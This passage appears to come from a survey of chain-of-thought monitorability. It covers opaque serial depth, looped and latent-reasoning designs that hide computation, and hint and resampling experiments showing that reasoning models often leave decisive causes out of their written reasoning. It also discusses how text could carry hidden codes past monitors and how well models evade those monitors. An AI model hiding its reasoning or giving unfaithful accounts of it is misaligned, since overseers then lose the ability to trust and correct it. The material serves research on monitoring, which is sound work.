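where C ranges over the circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the limit on size, a giant lookup table of every possible input would make almost any function look shallow.

Joining all of a language model's runs gives one large circuit, in which a person can interpret some of the nodes. The model's opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable node and the next. In an ordinary chain of thought, the interpretable nodes are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. This depth increases only slightly as the model writes more tokens.

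Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is impractical, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Most of the depth comes from long sums. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so multiplying 1,152 numbers by weights and adding the products costs 1 + 11 = 12. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. In 22 of them attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each costs 169. The other four cover the whole text and cost 181 each at the model's maximum length. Converting tokens to vectors at the start and vectors to scores at the end adds 48. The total is

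22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters have depths of 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662 elementary operations. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the smallest model's depth. Nobody knows how many elementary operations make up one step of reasoning, so these depths can be used to compare designs but not to determine how long a plan a model could form without writing it out.

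Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound automatically, with results about 28 per cent higher than those they worked out by hand. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, probably have less depth than ordinary ones. Their example scored 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had fewer layers (28 against 48) and a shorter text (512 tokens against 128,000). Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later ran the program on the Gemma 4 family in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, and there the mixture-of-experts model scored higher. It got 21,235 with 26 billion parameters, against 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter model without experts.

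Sheffield and colleagues wanted a stricter rule for which nodes count as interpretable. They accept a token only if pretraining on human material gave the model its initial use of it. The developer must not have added outputs with no such origin, nor altered the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. They also allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lowers the count. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of n tokens, their measure is roughly

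L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Depths are therefore comparable only within one definition. On the stricter measure, Sheffield and colleagues find no open chain-of-thought model above 17,000, and only slow growth in recent years, since developers have mostly let models write more instead of making them deeper.

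A developer can calculate either measure before training begins, when the design is still easy to change, but neither can replace a test of the finished model. Sheffield and colleagues regard DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score as a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long sequences of operations that involve very little computation.

### What the tokens carry

The depth argument proves that information passes through the tokens, but not that their plain meaning states it. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry 10 × 17 = 170 bits, enough to distinguish about 10⁵¹ messages. Many of those messages would mean the same thing to a reader, and the choice among them could carry other information. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, theorists have shown that a transformer could in principle hide computation in text undetectably. The auditor of a plan with 1,000 dependent steps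 therefore knows that the computation depends on the text, but not whether the text describes it faithfully.

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes two roles for a chain of thought. It is rationalisation if it only gives reasons for an answer the model could have reached without it, and computation if the model needs it to reach the answer. In the invented expenses example, the excuse about the trade fair is rationalisation and the sum "720 / 3 = 240" is computation. Experiments that catch models giving false reasons for easy answers mostly concern rationalisation, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could hide its reasoning on a task it can't do without writing.

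Emmons and colleagues tested that case with tasks hard enough that models succeeded only with a chain of thought, and checked whether the models could complete them while evading a monitor. The models struggled to do so without substantial help. This is the best direct evidence that needing to reason in text makes the text readable in practice as well as informative in theory, but the test covered only models available in mid-2025.

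A text can be necessary for one part of a computation and still omit another. The model with the secret limit of £250 needed to write out its sum, but the comparison with the limit was short enough to do in a single pass, and the text left it out. A model has to write out only the parts of a computation that are too long to do silently, and a bad motive may be short enough to stay out of the text.

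An earlier debate was about whether models could benefit from meaningless filler. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to solve artificial problems after producing a row of dots. The same networks could not solve these problems when they had to answer immediately, and they learned to use the dots only with specially designed training examples. This result is compatible with the depth argument, because a dot that appears regardless of the input carries nothing from the top layer back to the bottom. The dots add positions that work in parallel without increasing serial depth. Commercial models of the time gained nothing from filler. In late 2025, however, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that several newer models solved more mathematics problems without a chain of thought if irrelevant text, such as a list of numbers, came before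 the answer. Models can thus use extra tokens whose words contribute nothing, and what they can do without a chain of thought depends on more than depth. Since then, the larger worry has been designs that increase the depth itself.

### Designs that add hidden steps

Opaque serial depth rises when something other than a readable token carries results back to an earlier layer.

| Design | What carries results back | Opaque serial depth compared with one ordinary pass |
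|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Written tokens | The same |
| Whole network looped k times per token | Activations, until the next token | k times |
| Token mixtures, n steps | Weighted blends of tokens | The same for Brown-Cohen and colleagues, n times for Sheffield and colleagues |
| DiffusionGemma | Draft text and vectors | 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the vectors are readable, up to 28.6 times if not |
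| Continuous latent reasoning, n steps | Vectors | n times |
| Lasting memory made of activations | Stored vectors | No limit that follows from the size of the model and the length of the text |

In Astral Codex Ten's example of a looped transformer, data pass through layers 2 and 3 of a four-layer network three times, so they go through eight layers in all, as they would in an eight-layer network without loops. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as a larger model would. It doesn't suppress the visible chain of thought, though the model may need fewer written steps. Depth is easier to increase with loops than without them. One variant also shares its cache between loops, so early loops at one position can use the results of late loops at previous positions. Hidden results can then move down the network as well as up,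 and the depth grows with the number of tokens.

Researchers disagree about how much the looping reported by outlets such as Fortune (2026) matters for GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues find this less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth in depth. They think greater depth may have contributed substantially to Astra's lower monitorability. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, not architecture. Separating these explanations would require a comparison model with similar capability and less depth.

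COCONUT, a continuous latent reasoning method from Meta, feeds the network's last vector straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. The plan with 1,000 dependent steps still takes ten passes, but nothing readable links them. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each also has room for 64,000 bits, compared with a token's 17. After 1,000 passes linked this way, COCONUT's opaque depth would be 1,000 times that of a single pass. Some newer designs send vectors alongside ordinary tokens, so a model could keep writing normal text while the vectors carried its reasoning.

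Token mixtures show how much the measure depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. With token mixtures, the model passes on a blend of the likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these blends as readable because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. They cite evidence that only a few lines of reasoning in a blend matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because such blends do not appear in pretraining and have no clear equivalent in language. After 1,000 steps, the two groups' results for the same system would differ by a factor of 1,000. The mathematics of circuits cannot settle this, because the list of readable nodes has to be chosen before the measure can be calculated.

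For diffusion models, an experiment can help decide whether the intermediate state is readable. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. Between revisions it passes on the draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens to which it assigns high probability. Its opaque serial depth is 608,016 with 48 revisions if these vectors are unreadable, but 23,571 if they are readable. In normal use the model stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the higher figure to about a third.

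To test whether the vectors could be readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position, or of tokens with a probability above 3 per cent, and replaced everything else with a uniform background. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. On 800 user prompts, most of the tokens above the 3 per cent threshold were guesses at the word that finally appeared at that position or nearby. But many of the eight most likely tokens made no sense to a reader, because the first often had almost all the probability and the rest were arbitrary.

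Restricting the model gives stronger evidence than decoding a label from activations left unchanged, because later revisions depend on what the researchers kept. But the weights on those tokens are still continuous numbers, so the channel can carry more information than a short list of words. Readable drafts also don't explain how the model got from one to the next. If the answer changes from 8 to 7, a reader can see the change but not the reason for it. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as the matching Gemma 4 model, but warn that a different design, or heavy training on outcomes, could make such vectors much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as having high opaque depth, because pretraining did not clearly tie its vectors to text or other material that people understand. They also predict that methods of reading vectors will become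 less effective as models grow.

### Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

Even in an ordinary transformer, the case for reading the text also depends on the natural language prior, the tendency to use words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a node interpretable only if this prior holds and other training incentives are weak. The second condition is harder to meet in reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards text for being useful to the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that pretraining still has much more influence, but expect that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change this. Some drift from ordinary usage is already visible. Astral Codex Ten mentions Chinese models that mix English and Chinese, and others that develop their own jargon.

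Researchers can test whether a model uses only the ordinary meaning of its text by rewording every intermediate step. The model should do as well as before if it does, but worse if it depends on a private code that the rewording destroys. Performance may also fall just because the new wording is unfamiliar, so some researchers first train the model briefly on either the original or the reworded text.

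The results so far mostly suggest that models rely on the ordinary meaning of their reasoning text. Sheffield and colleagues cite a study in which rewording this text moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed expressions of doubt. They also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which a base model performed similarly whether it was trained on the finished model's reasoning texts or on paraphrases of them. This comparison tests what another model can learn from the texts, so it is only indirect evidence of how the finished model uses them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary text.

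These findings don't rule out a code that a model uses rarely, because average performance would hardly change if hidden content mattered in one case out of ten thousand. Occasional paraphrasing is also weak, because the model could complete several hidden steps between paraphrases and then openly state their result, which would survive the rewording.

Sheffield and colleagues describe an imaginary system in which fluent text would mean almost nothing. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn activations into text and then reconstruct the activations from it. A developer could insert this text step between every two passes of a model and train the whole system to get good results. A person could read all the text, but if the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the system would work just like one that passes vectors directly, and the words could become an arbitrary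 code for those vectors. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the text as opaque. Even a paraphrase test could miss the code if the developer trained the system to make the code survive rewording.

Their definition does not count an ordinary chain of thought as opaque, even if training garbles it or the developer penalises its length or content. They considered also requiring the text to remain legible, but tentatively decided against it because developers might then train their models to write clean English, which could make the text less honest and the loss of honesty harder to see.

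## Experiments that plant a hint and check whether the text mentions it

To measure how often a chain of thought leaves out what decided an answer, researchers need cases where they already know what decided it. The simplest way to get them is to plant the cause. The auditor of the expenses model did this by changing only the claimant's rank and then checking whether the text mentioned it. Most published experiments instead use multiple-choice questions with a hint that points to one of the options.

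### The design and its score

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the test in four steps. The model first answers a question without a hint. It then answers the same question with a hint at a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Young keeps the case only if the answer has changed and the new answer is the hinted one. Finally a judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought from the hinted run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is

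mention rate = (switches to the hinted option where the text acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option).

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, switches to the hinted option on 50 of them, and acknowledges the hint in its text for 15 of those 50. Its mention rate is 15/50, or 30 per cent. Researchers usually call this score faithfulness, although it measures only whether the text reports one known cause. It also doesn't show how often hints sway the model. A second model that switches on 4 questions and acknowledges the hint on one of them has a lower rate, 25 per cent, but it leaves out a decisive hint on 3 questions, compared with 35 for the first model.

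Some switches happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. One correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. If each question has four options and the first model also moved to each of the two remaining options 10 times, then about 10 of its 50 switches to the hinted option were probably chance. The hint had no influence to report in those cases, so the correction excludes them, and the rate becomes 15/40, or 37.5 per cent.

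The correction fails when the hint points to the right answer, because a second attempt gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints, on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and got 16 of those right the second time. A researcher who had added correct hints before the second run could have counted all 16 as hidden use of the hint.

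### The first experiments, in 2023

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. It added biasing features to prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, or by attributing an answer to an authority. These features changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' written explanations did not mention them. The paper established that a plausible explanation can omit a real cause, but it tested models that had not yet been trained to reason at length.

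In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the model's written reasoning rather than the question. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer of a 175-billion-parameter model changed. In one example, the model correctly worked out 24 per cent of 30 per cent as 7.2 per cent. When they inserted a false figure of 20 per cent, the model reached 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead.

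Having the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. Dots in place of the text did not improve accuracy, and rewording the text made little difference. Larger models mostly depended less on what they wrote, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its text more than others in its family, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

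These edits test whether the model's answer depends on the text, while the hint test checks whether the text mentions a particular cause of the answer. A model can pass either test and fail the other, which explains much of the later disagreement.

### Six hints and two reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the hint test to models trained to reason at length. The questions came from GPQA and from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and there were six kinds of hint. In the first, the user suggested an answer. In the second, a scripted earlier turn showed the model already giving that answer. The third was visual: a black square marked the right option in ten worked examples and the hinted option in the real question. The other three put the answer in metadata attached to the question, in the code of a grading function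 that the model was not supposed to see, or in a note stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use what it found.

A hint counted as used when the model switched to the hinted option, with the correction for chance described above. The text counted as reporting the hint only if it both mentioned the hint and relied on it. The text reported the hints that changed the answer 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Texts that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that reported it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before the gains levelled off.

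In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for following wrong hints. The model came to use the hints more, but still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Young takes this as a sign that training on outcomes separates behaviour from stated reasoning. Even if the mention rate stays constant, a monitor reading the text misses more hint-driven answers as the model follows hints more often. If a model mentions 2 per cent of the hints it follows, and training raises the share of questions on which it follows them from 10 to 90 per cent, the share on which it follows a hint without mentioning it rises from 9.8 to 88.2 per cent.

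### Newer models and different judges

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from nine families. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text mentioned the hint, and mention rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's parameter count had little to do with its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of a mention, and the version of DeepSeek-R1 being served may have changed.

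Young scored the same texts by a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Mention rate, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
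| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A keyword search gives full credit to a text that contains "the professor believes C, but let me work it out" and then reaches C by argument, but a judge that requires the text to depend on the hint may not. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) concludes that a single mention rate is not an objective property of a model.

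A project at Redwood Research ran into the same problem. Anthropic had written in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, that hint tests no longer worked because recent models had largely stopped using the hints. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on…* disputes this with results for thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed hints, although recent Claude models did so less than the two models that Chen and colleagues tested. A human designed the experiments and an automated system ran them. The researcher estimated about an 85 per cent chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

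The Redwood replication could not reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek-R1 when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but it came close to the published mention rate when the judge was the much older Claude 3 Opus. The two judges disagreed, for example, about R1's response to a case in which a competent patient refuses insulin. R1's reasoning repeatedly favours respecting her refusal and notes that the leaked grading code accepts only a court-appointed guardian. It considers following the code, then settles on the refusal again. The visible reply recommends the guardian for legal and medical reasons and doesn't mention the code, so a doctor who saw only the reply couldn't detect the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 counted the hint as reported because it explains the switch to the guardian. Claude 3 Opus did not, because the reasoning argues against relying on the code. Both readings are defensible.

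That gap between the reasoning and the reply is general. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

All thirty models in the Redwood replication reported wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap could come from models that solved the problem on a second attempt, but the median was still 19 points after Redwood removed every question that a model ever got right without a hint. Young cites a similar finding by Cornish and Rogers that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model can support a right answer with sound reasons, so it may have less cause to mention the hint. The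 GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely reported them, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may have omitted mentions of the hints.

Hints in these tests usually appear in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) places them where a working assistant would come across them. In one scenario, the model advises on a county vote about resettling refugees, and a profile, an email chain or a browsing history reveals that the user is liberal or conservative. The model receives this information either in the user's message or from a software tool. Gema and colleagues count a text as reporting the influence only if it states a decision to tailor the answer, because a text can mention a preference once and then endorse it throughout without disclosing that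 decision.

All 15 open-weight models stated that decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Two other models tried to detect from the transcripts whether an answer had followed the user's preference. Adding the chain of thought detectably helped the stronger one only when the cue was in the user's message. One weakness of this design, compared with the classic one, is that some answers may have matched the cue by coincidence, since the cues favoured opposite sides equally often and answers matched them in only 43 to 58 per cent of cases.

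### What an unmentioned hint does to the text

Zaman and Srivastava accept the results of the hint test but dispute the interpretation. They reran the test on three small models, and it classed at least 80 per cent of the texts as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other measures to the rejected texts. One replaces the text with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. The other trains the model to unlearn single reasoning steps and counts the text as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, the unlearning measure counted at least half of the rejected texts it could assess as faithful, for every task and hint. The dots measure gave lower figures, above 20 per cent in many settings and 60 per cent at most.

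Both alternatives measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, but a text can do so and still leave out the decisive cause, as the written sum did in the expenses example. The two measures therefore show that such texts affect the answer, but not that they include its decisive cause.

The mediation analysis is more informative. Let p(question, text) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular question and a particular text. Zaman and Srivastava compare

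direct effect = p(hinted question, old text) − p(plain question, old text), and

indirect effect = p(plain question, new text) − p(plain question, old text),

where the old text comes from the run without the hint and the new text from the run with it. As an invented case, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.40 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.35 when only the text is new. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.25. For the professor hint, they found an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the texts did not mention the hint. So the hint had altered the reasons the model wrote down, and those reasons moved the answer.

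The text can change in substance without mentioning the biasing feature, which corrects an assumption behind the early work. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes Turpin and colleagues' comparison as roughly holding the chain of thought constant while the feature varies. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave the hint out because they write statements that help them with the task, and acknowledging a hint often doesn't help. For a reader who wants to check the answer, these nudged texts may be worse than an excuse that had no effect on it, because they offer a real argument that the model would not otherwise have made.

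Zaman and Srivastava claim that many omissions are merely incomplete reporting. To test this, they sampled 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. For Google's gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90 per cent at k = 16. But it grows with k even when mentions are rare. If each text had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of sixteen texts would mention it 89 per cent of the time, and a monitor normally reads only one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curves for metadata and black squares stay almost flat, which they think random mentions would not produce. But random mentions with a probability near zero would also give a flat curve. Their judge was also weak, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent against human labels, although the findings held when they kept only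 texts without any of the hint's words.

### Causes that nobody planted

Even with a perfect judge, these experiments would measure only how often the text mentions the hints the researcher chose. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B's text mentioned the grader hint 96.4 per cent of the time and the professor's opinion 24.2 per cent of the time, so the model's average depends on the mix of hints. Nobody knows the mix of influences in ordinary use. Planted hints are also explicit parts of the prompt, which makes them easy to mention, whereas a habit acquired in training appears nowhere in the prompt.

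Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such habits without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, it answered No in 198 of 200 attempts, with reasoning that compared the hemispheres. It also answered No to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, the reasoning was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

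Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question had to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points, and the correct answer to the version it got wrong more often had to go against that lean. The share of pairs that met all three conditions was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

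The last figure is compatible with the 25 per cent mention rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues divided by the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, most of which may involve no bias. The method used by Arcuschin and colleagues also detects only a bias strong enough to produce regular contradictions, so it would usually miss a model that favours directors only in borderline claims.

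Without a planted hint, the cause of a model's answers is also less certain. Different wording may lead a model to recall different facts and reach different answers from them, in which case its stated reasoning would be accurate. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this but think rationalisation more likely, because the biases are systematic and probes could partly decode them from the activations before the reasoning began. But a bias present beforehand may not have determined the answer, and they describe their evidence as preliminary. They found another kind of omission in hard mathematics problems, where models reached correct answers through a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it, yet judged the same step illogical when asked about it separately.

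### Hints that take work to understand

METR objected in 2025 that a model does not need to write about a hint simple enough to understand immediately. Its researchers built 131 clues, many of which required a calculation or a small puzzle to decode. They replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that had whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical, and kept only problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. They tested how much using a clue depended on writing by measuring the probability the model gave to the clue's answer when it had to reply immediately.

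Where that probability was 1 per cent or less, METR found only three texts out of 21,272 that plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Chen and colleagues'. In METR's example, the model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2 and then adds 7, as the clue instructed. The text passes because it shows the calculation, although it gives a false source for it. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

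METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem and the solver's text, but not the clue, and asked it whether the solver had used one. o3 identified 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those without. It did about as well on clues the solver could use without writing anything out, even though the text often did not acknowledge them. But if one run in a thousand involved a clue, o3 would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case. The test may also have been easier than real monitoring. The runs with clues used problems too hard for the solver and an unnatural prompt that pushed it to use the clue, while the runs without clues used problems it could sometimes solve. Signs of difficulty or odd phrasing in the text could therefore have revealed which runs had a clue.

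*cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) compared easy and complex hints on 11 newer models. With easy hints, the share of answers that followed the hint without mentioning it was 3 to 38 percentage points above the share that reached the same option with no hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest excess. With complex hints, which required computation, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hints wrote out the decoding. Dhoot points out that the experiment cannot show whether the models were unable to decode the complex hints silently or merely less inclined to follow them. Models also differ in what they can compute without writing it out. Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply multi-digit numbers this way, but most of the others could not.

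METR expects the text to reveal much less about simple behaviour, such as taking protected characteristics into account when reading a CV or agreeing with whatever the user thinks. Following the usual hints is also simple behaviour. METR copied three hints from Anthropic, and every model it tested could read them without writing any reasoning first. Low mention rates on such hints are therefore weak evidence of how much the text would reveal about plans that take pages of working.

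## Experiments that measure which written steps change the answer

A hint test checks a text for one known cause, but it cannot show which of several hundred written sentences led the model to its answer. To investigate this, researchers use resampling, in which they stop the text after each step, let the model finish it many times, and record how often it reaches the same answer. If that proportion jumps after a step, the step made the answer more likely. Lanham and colleagues inserted text that the model had not written, whereas in resampling the model writes every word.

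### Value and advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe the effect of a step with two quantities from reinforcement learning. Let s be the question together with the steps written so far, and let r be 1 if the finished response gives a chosen answer and 0 if it doesn't. The value of s is

V(s) = E[r | s],

which is the probability that the model gives that answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the model has also written the next step, a. The advantage of the step is the difference:

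A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer because they want to know what drove the model's behaviour. A step towards a wrong answer can therefore have a high advantage.

In one example, a model checks itself twice while solving a competition geometry problem. At step 220 it writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. At step 305 it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first check changed nothing, although the two sentences look equally important. The second led the model to find a wrong sign in the coordinates and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to about 94 per cent, an advantage of 0.42.

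Most jumps are smaller and harder to tell from chance. Du and colleagues ran 50 completions from each point, which in the worst case is enough to reliably detect only jumps of about 0.28 or more between neighbouring points. Detecting a jump of 0.1 would take about 392 completions per point. They therefore looked for places where the value settled at a new level and pooled the completions on each side, so that 25 steps at one level provide 1,250 completions. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95 per cent probability that it changed the value by more than 0.1 in either direction, and if they could trace the change to that one step. When they split the completions in half, 97 to 99 per cent of the steps selected on one half passed again on the other, compared with 10 to 36 per cent for step-by-step comparison.

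In simulations, the method missed about half of the jumps of 0.15 and about a quarter of those of 0.2. It also assumes that the value changes abruptly, so when the simulated value climbed steadily over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the rise to a single step in 81 per cent of cases. In thinking mode, where the model writes long reasoning before it answers, up to 13 per cent of responses showed signs of such a climb.

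### How often a step is consequential

Du and colleagues tested three small open models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 180 mathematics problems. They took 30 problems from each of six collections, which range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to the American contest AIME. Each model answered every problem ten times with thinking mode off. The smallest model also answered problems from three of the collections with thinking mode on.

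About 1.8 per cent of the smallest model's steps were consequential without thinking mode, and about 0.5 per cent with it. Nearly every response to the AIME problems still contained at least one such step, but fewer responses did on the easier collections. Without thinking mode, the steps most often consequential were expressions of doubt and self-checks in correct responses, and the statement of the final answer in wrong ones. The result for wrong responses suggests that the model often made up the answer at the end instead of building towards it.

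Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of a correct answer through each response. They counted a response as high throughout if at least 32 of 50 completions were correct at every step, enough to be confident that the probability was above 0.5. Thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24 to 61 per cent, and moving from the smallest model to the largest raised it from 25 to 39 per cent. They conclude that thinking mode and scale help mainly because the model has in effect solved more of the problems before it starts to write.

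The data don't support that conclusion, because every completion from the first step includes all the reasoning that the model goes on to write. If a model needs three pages of working and reliably produces them, its response has a high value from the first word. Testing whether the model had the answer at the start would require a different method, such as demanding an immediate reply or looking for early commitment in the activations. The increase itself looks real. Du and colleagues left out thinking responses of more than 600 steps, about 19 per cent of the total, and these probably came from harder problems. Even if none of them had been high throughout, the share of responses that were would be about 49 per cent.

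### Why a necessary step can have no advantage

Du and colleagues illustrate the same limitation with a logical expression that a model evaluates piece by piece. The value of each sub-expression is logically necessary for the answer. But if the model is strong enough to write each sub-expression correctly on every attempt, resampling from any point gives the correct answer, and every step has an advantage of zero.

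They derive a formula for the effect of writing step a instead of any other step:

A_LOO(s, a) = A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s)),

where LOO stands for "leave one out" and π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes a at that point. Suppose the model writes a certain sum 98 per cent of the time and then always answers correctly, but answers correctly only 20 per cent of the time when it writes something else. The value before the step is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.984, so the advantage is only 0.016, far below the threshold of 0.1. The leave-one-out advantage is 0.016 / 0.02 = 0.8. In the invented expenses example, the written sum "720 / 3 = 240" would behave in this way. It is load-bearing, but the model always writes it, so it has no advantage.

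Du and colleagues did not measure the leave-one-out version, because deciding whether two differently worded steps are the same step is difficult. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had attempted something similar. They replaced each sentence by resampling and kept only the completions in which an automatic measure of similarity showed that the replacement had a different meaning. They then measured the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

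importance(S) = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S).

Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 100 completions per sentence, and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. They call the influential sentences thought anchors.

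In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumed that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. That is one too many, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. An older test, in which the model is interrupted and made to answer at once, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation it had decided on.

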